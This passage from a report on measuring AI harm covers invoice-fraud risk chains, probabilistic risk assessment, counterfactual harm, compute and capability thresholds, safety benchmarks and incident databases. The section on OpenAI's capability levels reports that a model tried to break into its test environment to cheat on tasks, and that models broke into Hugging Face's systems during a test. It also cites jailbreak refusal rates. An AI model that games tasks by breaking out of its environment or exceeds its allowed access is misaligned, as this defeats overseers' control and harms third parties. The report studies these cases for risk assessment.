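The errors in these estimates may also be correlated, since misjudging the gang's skill could make several estimates wrong in the same direction. If all four errors always moved together, the 90% range would be the full $1,250 to $320,000. Simulation cannot correct poor ranges, and a smooth curve drawn from 10,000 simulated years can make guesses look like data. Jackson and colleagues describe a six-step method that has been used to run this kind of simulation for AI-assisted cyberattacks, with expert estimates as inputs.

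Uncertainty about the probabilities in the chain is also different from chance variation in losses. Even if every probability were exactly right, the firm would lose nothing in about two years out of three and could lose $200,000 or more in a bad year. Better research would narrow the range for the average loss, but losses would still vary just as much from year to year. Touzet and colleagues therefore recommend that analysts of high-stakes AI risks present a family of curves. Each curve shows how likely losses of different sizes are, and the spread between the curves shows how uncertain the analyst is.

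### Where the bottleneck lies

When the steps of a chain are simply multiplied together, doubling any probability doubles the expected loss. If the gang's emails became twice as convincing, the building firm's expected loss would rise from $20,000 to $40,000. This assumes that for each email there is a separate one-in-ten chance that somebody skips the phone call.

It is at least as plausible that phoning is a habit. Suppose nine firms in ten always call and one in ten never does. If a firm starts calling after it loses money, it loses money at most once a year. Each email to a firm that never calls has a 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04 chance of succeeding, so the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98%. The table compares the average loss per firm under the two assumptions.

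| Change | Staff skip calls at random | Calling is a fixed habit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $4,916 |
| Clerks believe twice as many emails | $40,000 | $4,999 |
| Calls not made double | $40,000 | $9,831 |

If firms' habits stay fixed, doubling the persuasiveness of the emails raises the loss by less than 2%. The gang already robs nearly every firm that does not phone its suppliers, and it cannot rob the others however well it writes. Because the phone calls limit the loss, a survey of how many firms make them would be a good surrogate for this harm, and a test of how persuasively a model writes would be a poor one.

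A bottleneck can move when a system gains a new ability. A model that could answer the phone in the supplier's voice might barely increase the number of emails that clerks believe, but it would expose the nine in ten firms that were previously safe. An analyst can use the chain to see which new ability to look for, but only if they have thought of one that could defeat the barrier.

### A nuclear method adapted to AI

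Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, have adapted probabilistic risk assessment, the method that nuclear engineers use, for general-purpose AI. Their assessors work through four kinds of "aspect":

- Capabilities are what the system can do, such as write persuasively or plan.
- Domain knowledge is what it knows that could enable harm, such as how firms check invoices.
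- Affordances are the inputs, tools and surroundings that let it act, such as access to an email account.
- Impact domains are where the harm happens: to individuals, society or the natural world.

The assessors take each aspect in turn, hold the others constant and ask what harm would become possible if that aspect reached its highest plausible level. They also consider whether a model causes harm by doing its task well, as with the fraudulent emails, or by doing it badly, as with the pharmacy chatbot in the earlier example. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the first kind, harmful competence, to cause the larger harms and find it harder to test for, since ordinary tests are designed to find mistakes.

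Assessors then trace paths forwards from a capability, such as persuasive writing, or from a piece of knowledge or an affordance. This can reveal harms that nobody has yet suffered. They also trace paths backwards from a harm, such as a missing payment, which keeps the analysis tied to harms that people recognise.

For the likelihood of a path, Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified formula with three factors:

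P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

For invoice fraud, the first two factors are close to 1, since current models can write a convincing email and criminals would use them. Almost all the uncertainty is in the third factor, which contains the filter, the clerk, the phone call and the bank. The formula is more useful for a harm such as a new biological weapon, where the capability itself may not exist. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to break paths down further and to account for dependence between steps and for the number of opportunities. Assessors can also use test results as partial evidence for individual links, such as a finding that testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, after considering how closely the test resembled real use.

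Assessors place each result in a band because the evidence isn't precise enough to support exact figures. The figures below are the lower limits of the six harm bands.

| Level | Deaths | Damage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2, tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3, severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
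| 4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

At most levels of the scale, one death is equivalent to $10 million of damage. The $40 billion at level 4 doesn't fit this ratio and is probably a misprint for $400 billion. Up to level 4, one death is also equivalent to about 300 people being out of work for a year.

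Most likelihood bands cover a factor of ten. The highest runs from certainty to 1 in 10, and the lowest covers events less likely than 1 in a trillion. A matrix converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

A theft of $50,000 is far below the first harm band. If 10,000 firms each lost an average of $4,916, the total would be about $49 million, which is level 1. An assessor who considered one firm at a time would therefore miss the harm. To help avoid this, the method lists ways that harm spreads or grows, such as small harms that add up and failures that affect many organisations at once.

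The final report card shows the highest risk level among the paths for each group of aspects. If assessors still disagree after discussion, it uses their highest well-justified estimate. Both rules raise the result, while any path the assessors missed lowers it, and nobody knows which effect is larger. In 2025 the workbook for applying the method was an early version in its first user tests, and Wisakanto and colleagues had not yet published full case studies. They expect that different teams may not reproduce each other's results exactly, especially for unprecedented events.

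### What makes a harm the AI's

Criminals committed invoice fraud before language models existed, so AI accounts for only part of the $4,916 that each firm loses on average. Suppose clerks believe one in 20 of the emails that people write, rather than one in ten, and everything else stays the same, including the firms' habits. The average loss without AI would then be $4,337, which makes the uplift $579 per firm, or about 12% of the total.

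This comparison works for a population, but an investigator may have to decide how much harm the AI did to one firm that lost $50,000. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action instead. They show that any definition based only on what happened gives the wrong answer in some cases. For example, two patients may take the same drug and die, although one would have lived without it and the other would have died anyway.

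Because nobody can observe what would have happened, their definition averages over the possibilities:

harm = Σ P(y* | what happened) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here y is the actual outcome, y* is an outcome that the default action could have produced, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. The maximum counts only losses, so a benefit in one possible world cannot cancel a harm in another.

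In the default case, people write the emails to the robbed firm. If any clerk who would believe a human's email would also believe the model's, there is an 88% chance that the firm would have lost money that year anyway. Assuming it would have lost the same amount, the AI's harm is the remaining 12% of $50,000, or about $5,900. The average over all the firms is again $579.

The choice of default can also reveal harm that an average hides. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) examines software that narrows down an expert's options, and its default is the expert working alone. The software causes harm only when the expert gets a case wrong with it that she would have got right alone. Suppose a doctor is right in 80 of 100 cases alone and in 90 with the software, which corrects 15 of her mistakes but leads her into 5 new ones. Average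 accuracy improves by 10 points, but the software still harms 5 patients. Researchers never see the same doctor decide the same case both with and without the software, but the paper shows that, under certain assumptions, they can estimate the average harm or put limits on it from existing records.

A simple comparison with the default can give a strange answer when a second cause would have produced the same harm. Suppose the firm loses $50,000 to the AI-written email at noon, but a human fraudster would otherwise have taken the same sum at one o'clock. The firm would have been no better off without the email, so the comparison gives a harm of zero, although most people would still say the email harmed the firm.

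*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm through causation instead. An event harms someone if it is an actual cause of an outcome worse for them than a default level of well-being. To test whether an event is an actual cause, the analyst removes it but may hold some other facts as they really were. The human fraudster in fact took nothing. If we hold that fixed and remove the AI email, the firm keeps its money, so the email was a cause of the loss and harmed the firm.

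A related paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), measures the amount of harm as the gap between the actual outcome and the worse of the default and alternative outcomes. In its example, a waiter's customary tip is worth 0.2, but the best available tip is worth only 0.05, so a tip worth 0.01 harms the waiter by 0.04 rather than 0.19. For the robbed firm, both the default and the alternative are that it keeps its money, so the harm is the full $50,000.

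Two causes can also act together when either alone would have been enough. For example, the clerk might receive an AI-written email and, at the same moment, a phone call from a human accomplice, either of which would have convinced her. A simple test that removes only the email or only the call would count neither as a cause. Some definitions of actual cause count each as a cause because they let the analyst test it with the other removed. Others let the analyst hold facts fixed only at their actual values, and count the pair as a single cause. In an incident record, it is practical to enter the $50,000 once and list both causes, which the OECD's reporting framework allows.

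Richens and colleagues conclude that the two accounts nearly coincide when there is one action and one outcome. One remaining difference is that Beckers and colleagues use a default level of well-being as a cut-off, which somebody has to choose. For a firm, "not robbed" is an easy choice, but it is much less obvious how content a chatbot's users would otherwise have been.

The causal account suits a record of what happened in one incident, but adding up such records would overstate how much harm AI has added. In the fraud example, it would attribute $4,916 per firm to AI instead of $579. A regulator who wants to know how much harm a model adds needs the comparison with a baseline.

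### Paths that nobody listed

A chain includes only the paths that somebody thought of, and nobody can list every way in which a general-purpose model might cause harm. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling such a system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Jackson and colleagues report that participants at an expert workshop suggested that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk, because they cover only some possible scenarios. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that it is low enough.

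Wisakanto and colleagues reply that assessors should prefer breadth to depth, and "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their list of aspects is meant to make assessors look beyond familiar dangers. This should reduce the number of missed paths, though nobody can count those that remain.

Working backwards from the harm also helps, because barriers close to the harm can block paths the analyst has not listed. The phone call to the supplier stops a fraud that begins with an email, a forged letter or a hacked account, whether or not the analyst considered all three. It does not stop fraud by a dishonest employee who skips the call.

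Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models with different assumptions. If the models give different total losses but all show that phone calls prevent more loss than better spam filters, the firm knows to start with phone calls. Agreement between models is weaker evidence that the list of scenarios is complete, since models built from the same scenarios will have the same gaps. Sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the result changes when an estimate changes, has the same limit because it covers only the estimates already in the model.

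A more capable model may open many paths to harm at once, including some that nobody has described. Surrogate metrics may have an advantage here, because a capability score would rise with all of them. But the score would rise just as much if barriers blocked every path.

For frequent harms, analysts can check a chain's prediction against the total harm recorded. If the building firms' accounts showed an average loss of $9,000 a year to invoice fraud, but the chain predicted $4,916, either an estimate would be wrong or the tree would be missing a path by which the firms lose money. Analysts cannot make this check for a disaster that has never happened, and Wisakanto and colleagues accept that their method cannot fully address risks that nobody has imagined.

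## Capability scores, computing power and release counts as stand-ins for harm

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three measures that developers and lawmakers can use to decide which safeguards a new AI model needs. Training compute, the computing power used to train a model, is easy to measure early but is the furthest removed from harm. A model's capabilities are a better guide to the danger. Direct estimates of risk would be best, but Koessler and colleagues consider them too unreliable to decide on alone. Counts of releases and downloads show how widely people can use a model, which neither compute nor capability measures.

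### Computing power

By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

This model would be just over the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which counts a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their safety tests and security measures to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's Transparency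 in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect a year later, uses the same threshold.

Training compute leaves out almost every link between a model and a harm. Training a model to refuse requests for malicious software adds little to the total, which also does not depend on who uses the model or for what. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, points out that people can make a model more capable after its release by connecting it to other software or giving it more computing time for each answer. They can also combine several models that each looked safe when tested alone by their developers.

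Koessler and colleagues recommend compute only as a first filter, to identify models that need a closer look. Anthropic used it this way in its first safety policy, from 2023, which called for new tests each time training compute grew fourfold. A false alarm leads to some unnecessary testing, so the filter can be crude as long as few dangerous models fall below its threshold. Compute would be useless for rating incidents, because every incident involving the same model would get the same score.

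### Capability levels at OpenAI and Anthropic

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. OpenAI sets its own in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, and write working attacks that exploit them, without human help.
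- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at this level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In specialist-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and, separately, gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

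This is good evidence that Astra could attack computers, but the Critical level does not indicate how often it will. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. In tests using requests designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These precautions make harm less likely, but Astra remains at the Critical level.

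The level also does not measure whether a model would attack without being asked. OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding system. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra, the more capable attacker, never did. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical. An attack by Astra might have done more damage, but the level alone would not have predicted which model would cause an incident first.

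Anthropic has one level for help with making known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with making new ones (CB-2). In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026), Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The model differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos below CB-2. These weaknesses limit how well it can replace scarce experts. MCNAIR independently reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and noted how much the decision to keep that model below CB-2 depended on evaluations requiring a lot of human work. Such evaluations may be closer to real use than automatic tests, but they are harder for outsiders to repeat.

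Anthropic has also changed the definition of CB-2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that a model once had to "significantly help threat actors" to reach this level, but must now "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise". He thinks this weakens the policy because the new threshold is harder to reach, and he objects that Anthropic's system card called the change a clarification. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for new weapons among recent policy changes. A list of models that have reached CB-2 would therefore reflect changes in the definition as well as in the models.

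A single capability level also cannot describe the risk from every user. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses the image of a ladder and a gate in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026). The gate is the point at which a particular harm, such as the release of a deadly virus, becomes feasible. The ladder is everything that helps a person reach it, including money, materials and skill. AI can add rungs, but a state laboratory starts much higher than a novice, and a model can write laboratory instructions without supplying the virus. The height of the gate represents how hard the harm is to cause, which is separate from how severe it would be.

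### One model, two scores

A capability score also depends on how testers run the model. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which a model must work out how to act in unfamiliar environments, all of which humans can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed to manage the information the model works with.

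The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other developers' models. ARC-AGI-3 does not test for dangerous abilities, but a test that does could be just as sensitive to the harness. If a law required extra safeguards for models that scored over 80%, Astra would need them with one harness but not the other. The higher score would be the better guide to the risk of misuse, because a criminal can use whichever harness works best. However, a developer that wanted to avoid the safeguards would have a reason to report the lower score.

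### What safety tests measure

Developers also use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, to compare how safe their models are. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They classified 170 (81%) as testing only for risks that the designers had specified in advance, for example with a fixed list of prompts that might produce abusive text. Another 33 searched for new examples of anticipated risks, and only two looked for behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

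The review also found that 166 benchmarks, or 79%, mainly or only report how often a model passes or fails, so a rude reply and instructions for a bomb can each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. In 143 of the benchmarks, testers send a single message and judge the reply, so they could miss harm that builds up over a long conversation. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative.

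*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) found similar gaps in nearly 800 measures of AI ethics from computing research. Most concern fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and they mainly assess the model or its outputs. Few account for how the parts of a larger system affect each other, and many have little connection to where people experience harm. In the earlier pharmacy example, such a measure would cover the chatbot's answer but not the patient who reads it or the pharmacist who might have corrected it.

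A benchmark score can still be useful as one step in the chain from failure to harm. Yu and colleagues show this with copyright claims against a company whose users trick GPT-4 Turbo into reproducing protected text. They start with the model's failure rate on a benchmark and use rough estimates for the other steps.

| Step | Estimate | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Queries a year on a medium-sized platform | 3.6 million | 3.6 million queries |
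| Share that try to get around the safeguards | 1% | 36,000 attempts |
| Share of attempts that succeed (benchmark failure rate) | 0.6% | 216 infringements |
| Share of infringements that lead to legal action | 0.2% | 0.43 claims |
| Average damages per claim | $31,591 | About $13,600 |

Yu and colleagues estimate the loss only to an order of magnitude, about $10,000 a year. This is probably too high for these inputs, because the 1% includes attempts to get around the safeguards for any purpose, not just copying. A platform with a million users a day would have losses hundreds of times larger at the same failure rate. The benchmark supplies only one of the five numbers, so a buyer who compares two models by that number alone assumes the other four are equal.

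Differences in how often people make each kind of request can matter more than differences in failure rates. Yu and colleagues multiplied the share of harmful requests that Claude 3 Haiku did not refuse by how common such requests are in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The share not refused varied ninefold across four categories of harm, but the adjusted rates varied roughly a thousandfold, from about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm to about 1 in 100 for the highest category. That category could be either violence or sexual content, because two rows in the published table seem to have swapped figures. A ranking by harm could be different again, because one bad answer about self-harm may do far more damage than one violent story.

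Yu and colleagues also tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, the models behind ChatGPT and Claude each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. But the researchers estimated about 14 times as much potential harm from the ChatGPT model, mostly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate relies on an assumed number of conversations per month and on an AI grader that agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sample answers. The researchers did not count how many teenagers were actually harmed.

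### Counting releases and downloads

Release and download counts are used to estimate how far AI has spread. Stanford University's annual AI Index counts notable new models by country, and Hugging Face shows how often people downloaded each model in the past month. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can classify a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, and one criterion is whether the developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

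Counts of releases and downloads don't record what people do with a model. It also isn't always clear what counts as one release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as configurations of the same model with different safeguards. A count could include them as one release or two, although people have very different opportunities to misuse them. Download counts don't reliably track use, because one company might download a model once and offer it to a million customers, while a student might download it ten times and never run it.

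A large change at the start of a causal chain can shrink before it reaches the end. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study of software development by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. AI tools increased coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match. Someone who judged AI's effect by coding activity would have greatly overestimated the increase in software use.

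The study concerns useful output, so it is not evidence about harm. Still, criminals who write code face similar limits, since they need targets with the right flaws and a way to profit from each attack. Doubling the amount of malicious code therefore need not double the number of victims. A single program that spreads by itself, however, can infect a huge number of computers.

### The case for thresholds, and how to set them

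The main advantage of capability thresholds is that a developer can act on them before anyone is hurt. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Its staff had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. OpenAI immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the Critical rating in September and released Astra two days later with stronger protections.

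Capability tests can also rule out some kinds of harm. If a model cannot find software flaws, criminals cannot use it to find them, however many try. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, provided that the testers tried hard to bring out the model's abilities. A high score does not show whether barriers further along the chain would prevent the harm. Stopping a model that would have been harmless deprives its users of whatever benefits it would have brought.

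Koessler and colleagues accept that capability is an imperfect measure of risk, but they propose a better way to choose the thresholds. It starts with a risk threshold, a limit on how likely a given amount of harm may be. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. The method has three steps:

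1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Build a model of how a capability could lead to harm.
3. Work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

Suppose a regulator in the earlier invoice fraud example decides that AI may add no more than $5,000 a year to a building firm's expected losses. The capability to limit is persuasiveness, meaning the share of fraudulent emails that clerks believe, counting only those that get past the spam filter. When people write these emails, clerks believe 5% of them. The table shows how persuasive an AI model would have to be to reach the $5,000 limit, depending on firms' practices for phoning suppliers.

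| Phone calls to suppliers | Yearly loss without AI | Threshold for persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff skip one call in ten at random | $10,000 | 7.5% |
| Staff skip one call in 20 at random | $5,000 | 10% |
| One firm in ten never calls and the rest always do | $4,337 | None |

In the first case, a model whose emails fool clerks 10% of the time is over the threshold. If staff become twice as careful, the same model is exactly at the threshold. In the last case, the phone calls are the bottleneck, so even a perfectly persuasive model could add only $663, and a threshold for persuasiveness would be pointless.

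If regulators express different risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, they can apply the same limit to cyberattacks and biological weapons. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it found was acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. Neither threshold should be the only basis for a decision.

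They also observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely this was. Touzet, Wisakanto, Jackson and their colleagues have since worked on methods for the second step, modelling how capability leads to harm. OpenAI still defines its Critical cyber level by what a model can do. Anthropic now also publishes reports that consider capabilities, behaviour and safeguards together. On this basis, it judges the risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developers' intentions to be "low", which is difficult to compare with a numerical limit.

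### Checking capability against recorded harm

The case for capability thresholds relies mainly on reasoning about how models could cause harm. Researchers could test this reasoning by comparing many models' capability scores, recorded before release, with the harm per user afterwards. They would need to count users as well as incidents, since a popular model will appear in more incident reports even if it is no more dangerous than others.

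Researchers would also have to allow for safeguards. Developers put the strongest safeguards on the most capable models, so if the safeguards work, these models may cause less recorded harm than weaker ones. A researcher who ignored this could conclude that capability does not matter, when in fact capability thresholds had triggered safeguards that prevented harm. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 could help to separate the two effects because they are the same model with different safeguards. Any difference in harm per user would come from the safeguards or from who uses each version and for what.

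## What incident databases record about severity and causes

Researchers need records of harm to compare models' capabilities with the harm the models cause. Journalists write most of the public records. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, collects their articles in the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened in November 2020. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review it before adding it. Reports about the same event share an incident number.

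*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that the database had more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. Some are near misses. One entry may cover a single injury, while another covers a press account that combines many related cases. The number of incidents therefore doesn't match the number of harmful events or measure their severity. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs an AI Incident Tracker that adds severity ratings. Its main page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, reports 1,600 rated incidents.

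### From press report to severity rating

Annotators at CSET classified more than 200 incidents by hand, using Hoffmann and Frase's framework. To handle larger numbers, Mylius (2025) used a large language model in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. His tool calls the model twice for each incident. The first call summarises the reports and lists the harms. The second rates the severity of those harms, using only structured information about them. Mylius separated the two steps because commentary in the articles had led the model to misjudge incidents. The tool also stores a short reason for every rating so that readers can check it.

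The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories of harm, each with five levels of severity from negligible to catastrophic. Ten come from CSET's framework: physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment, and harm to civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. The initiative later added psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and epistemic harm, which concerns what people know and believe.

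*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts that used a ten-category scale of this kind. MIT FutureTech, a research group, has published the definitions the experts received, and the table gives those for two of the categories.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
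| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

The steps are uneven. Levels 2, 3 and 4 each cover a hundredfold range of financial losses, and no level covers a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion. An accident that kills 150 people and a disaster that kills 900,000 are both level 4. If "casualties" means deaths, the scale equates one death with a loss of $1 million at the bottom of level 3, but with only $10,000 at the top of level 4, where a million deaths match a loss of $10 billion. By comparison, Wisakanto and colleagues' scale mostly equates one death with $10 million.

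Mylius does not claim that a 3 in one category is as bad as a 3 in another. The survey needed this kind of equivalence because it told experts to use the highest level whenever a risk could cause several types of harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, a level 5 harm to democracy, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They also warn that small changes to the definitions could change which risks appear likely to be catastrophic.

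### How well the ratings agree with people's

In spot-checks, Mylius found that the model's rating differed from a human's by one or two levels in roughly 20% of incidents, and by much more in a few. Differences were more common in categories that depend on wording, such as toxic content, than in those with numbers. He traced some of the largest differences to reports that were inconsistent or lacked detail.

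Raw agreement can be misleading here because most ratings are low. If two raters each gave a 1 to 78% of incidents at random, they would agree on at least 0.78² = 61% of them. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

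*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) also reports kappa values for its rating system. Three people and a language model judged whether incidents matched a question about injuries from self-driving vehicles. The average kappa was 0.69 between the model and a person, and 0.56 between two people. On a question about chatbots, the average between the model and a person was 0.81, although one person agreed with the model so perfectly that they may have seen its labels. These figures measure agreement on which incidents to count, which is easier to decide than how severe each one was.

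There is less evidence about the MIT tracker itself. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers. The experts rated severity, among other things, for only 10 incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says the tool agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, and promises an article with the details. The tracker's main page still states that nobody has completed a systematic validation study.

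Even if the model and the human raters agreed perfectly, their scores could still be wrong, because they are based on the same articles. If a journalist did not find out that a patient later died, every rater will score the incident too low.

### Direct, indirect and inferred harm

The tracker gives each incident up to three ratings in each category. A direct rating covers harm the incident itself caused, an indirect rating covers secondary harm, and an inferred rating covers harm that is likely given the reports but not described in them. In the pharmacy example, the patient's illness would be direct harm, and the wages her husband loses while caring for her would be indirect harm. If other customers probably received the same wrong answer, any harm to them would be inferred.

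*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed these ratings for the 1,498 incidents in the tracker on 10 June 2026, using the ten original categories. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) were at level 1 and 10 were at level 5. The level 1 ratings are hard to interpret because "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. The level 5 ratings are hard to believe because, by the definitions in the table above, ten AI incidents would each have caused a direct loss of at least $100 billion. Either the model applied a different definition or some of these ratings are wrong.

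Giudici and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of harm deserve attention first. One of their measures, AIH, comes from *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) and rises as more of a category's incidents receive high ratings. The other measures come from economics. A Lorenz curve shows how unequally income is distributed, the Gini index summarizes that curve as a number, and a Lorenz zonoid extends the curve to several quantities at once. Giudici and colleagues counted the incidents at each of the five levels, separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm, and measured how unevenly the incidents were spread across the levels.

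| Category | AIH, direct harm | Average level this implies | Concentration (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 1.65 | 0.359 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 1.34 | 0.391 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 1.14 | 0.438 |
| Infrastructure | 0.251 | 1.01 | 0.459 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.461 |

They conclude that environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democratic harms are the most concentrated and "may warrant closer examination". But a category is also highly concentrated if nearly all its incidents are at level 1. If every incident had a 1 for direct, indirect and inferred harm, the Gini index in the table would be 0.462, almost exactly the score for environmental harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, an older page of the tracker, reports only one incident with direct environmental damage above negligible. Across all ten categories, the ranking by concentration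 is almost the reverse of the ranking by direct AIH, with only financial harm and unequal treatment out of place. In these data, high concentration mostly indicates that little harm was recorded, and Giudici and colleagues caution that concentration does not by itself indicate greater severity.

*AI Harmonics* applied AIH to a different database, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository, where people label the incidents. Vei and colleagues found the highest scores for political and physical harms, and the ranking stayed stable when they changed the order of severity or added errors to the labels. In the MIT data, physical harm ranks only seventh of ten for direct harm. A ranking can therefore be stable within one database and still differ in another that has different incidents, categories and raters.

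### Why levels cannot be added or averaged

Suppose each level of a scale represents ten times as much harm as the one below, so that levels 1 to 5 represent 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units. The levels of one incident at level 1 and another at level 5 total 6 and average 3, as do those of two incidents at level 3. But the first pair did 10,001 units of harm, about 50 times the 200 units done by the second. On the financial scale above, a single level 5 loss is at least $100 billion, which is at least 500 times the total of two level 3 losses, at most $200 million.

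Averaging across categories is just as misleading. An incident that killed two million people but scored 1 in the tracker's other 12 categories would average 1.3, lower than an incident that killed nobody and scored 2 in every category.

One remedy is to rate each incident by its highest score in any category. The MIT AI Risk Initiative offers a chart of these scores, and Saeri and colleagues told their experts to use the same rule. It keeps several 1s from obscuring a 5, but it ignores all harms except the worst. The table compares three invented incidents.

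| Incident | Highest level | Total at $10 million per death | Total at $1 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnostic tool's error kills one patient | 3 | $10 million | $1 million |
| A trading program loses a bank $90 million | 3 | $90 million | $90 million |
| A hospital system's failure kills 60 patients and costs $50 million | 3 | $650 million | $110 million |

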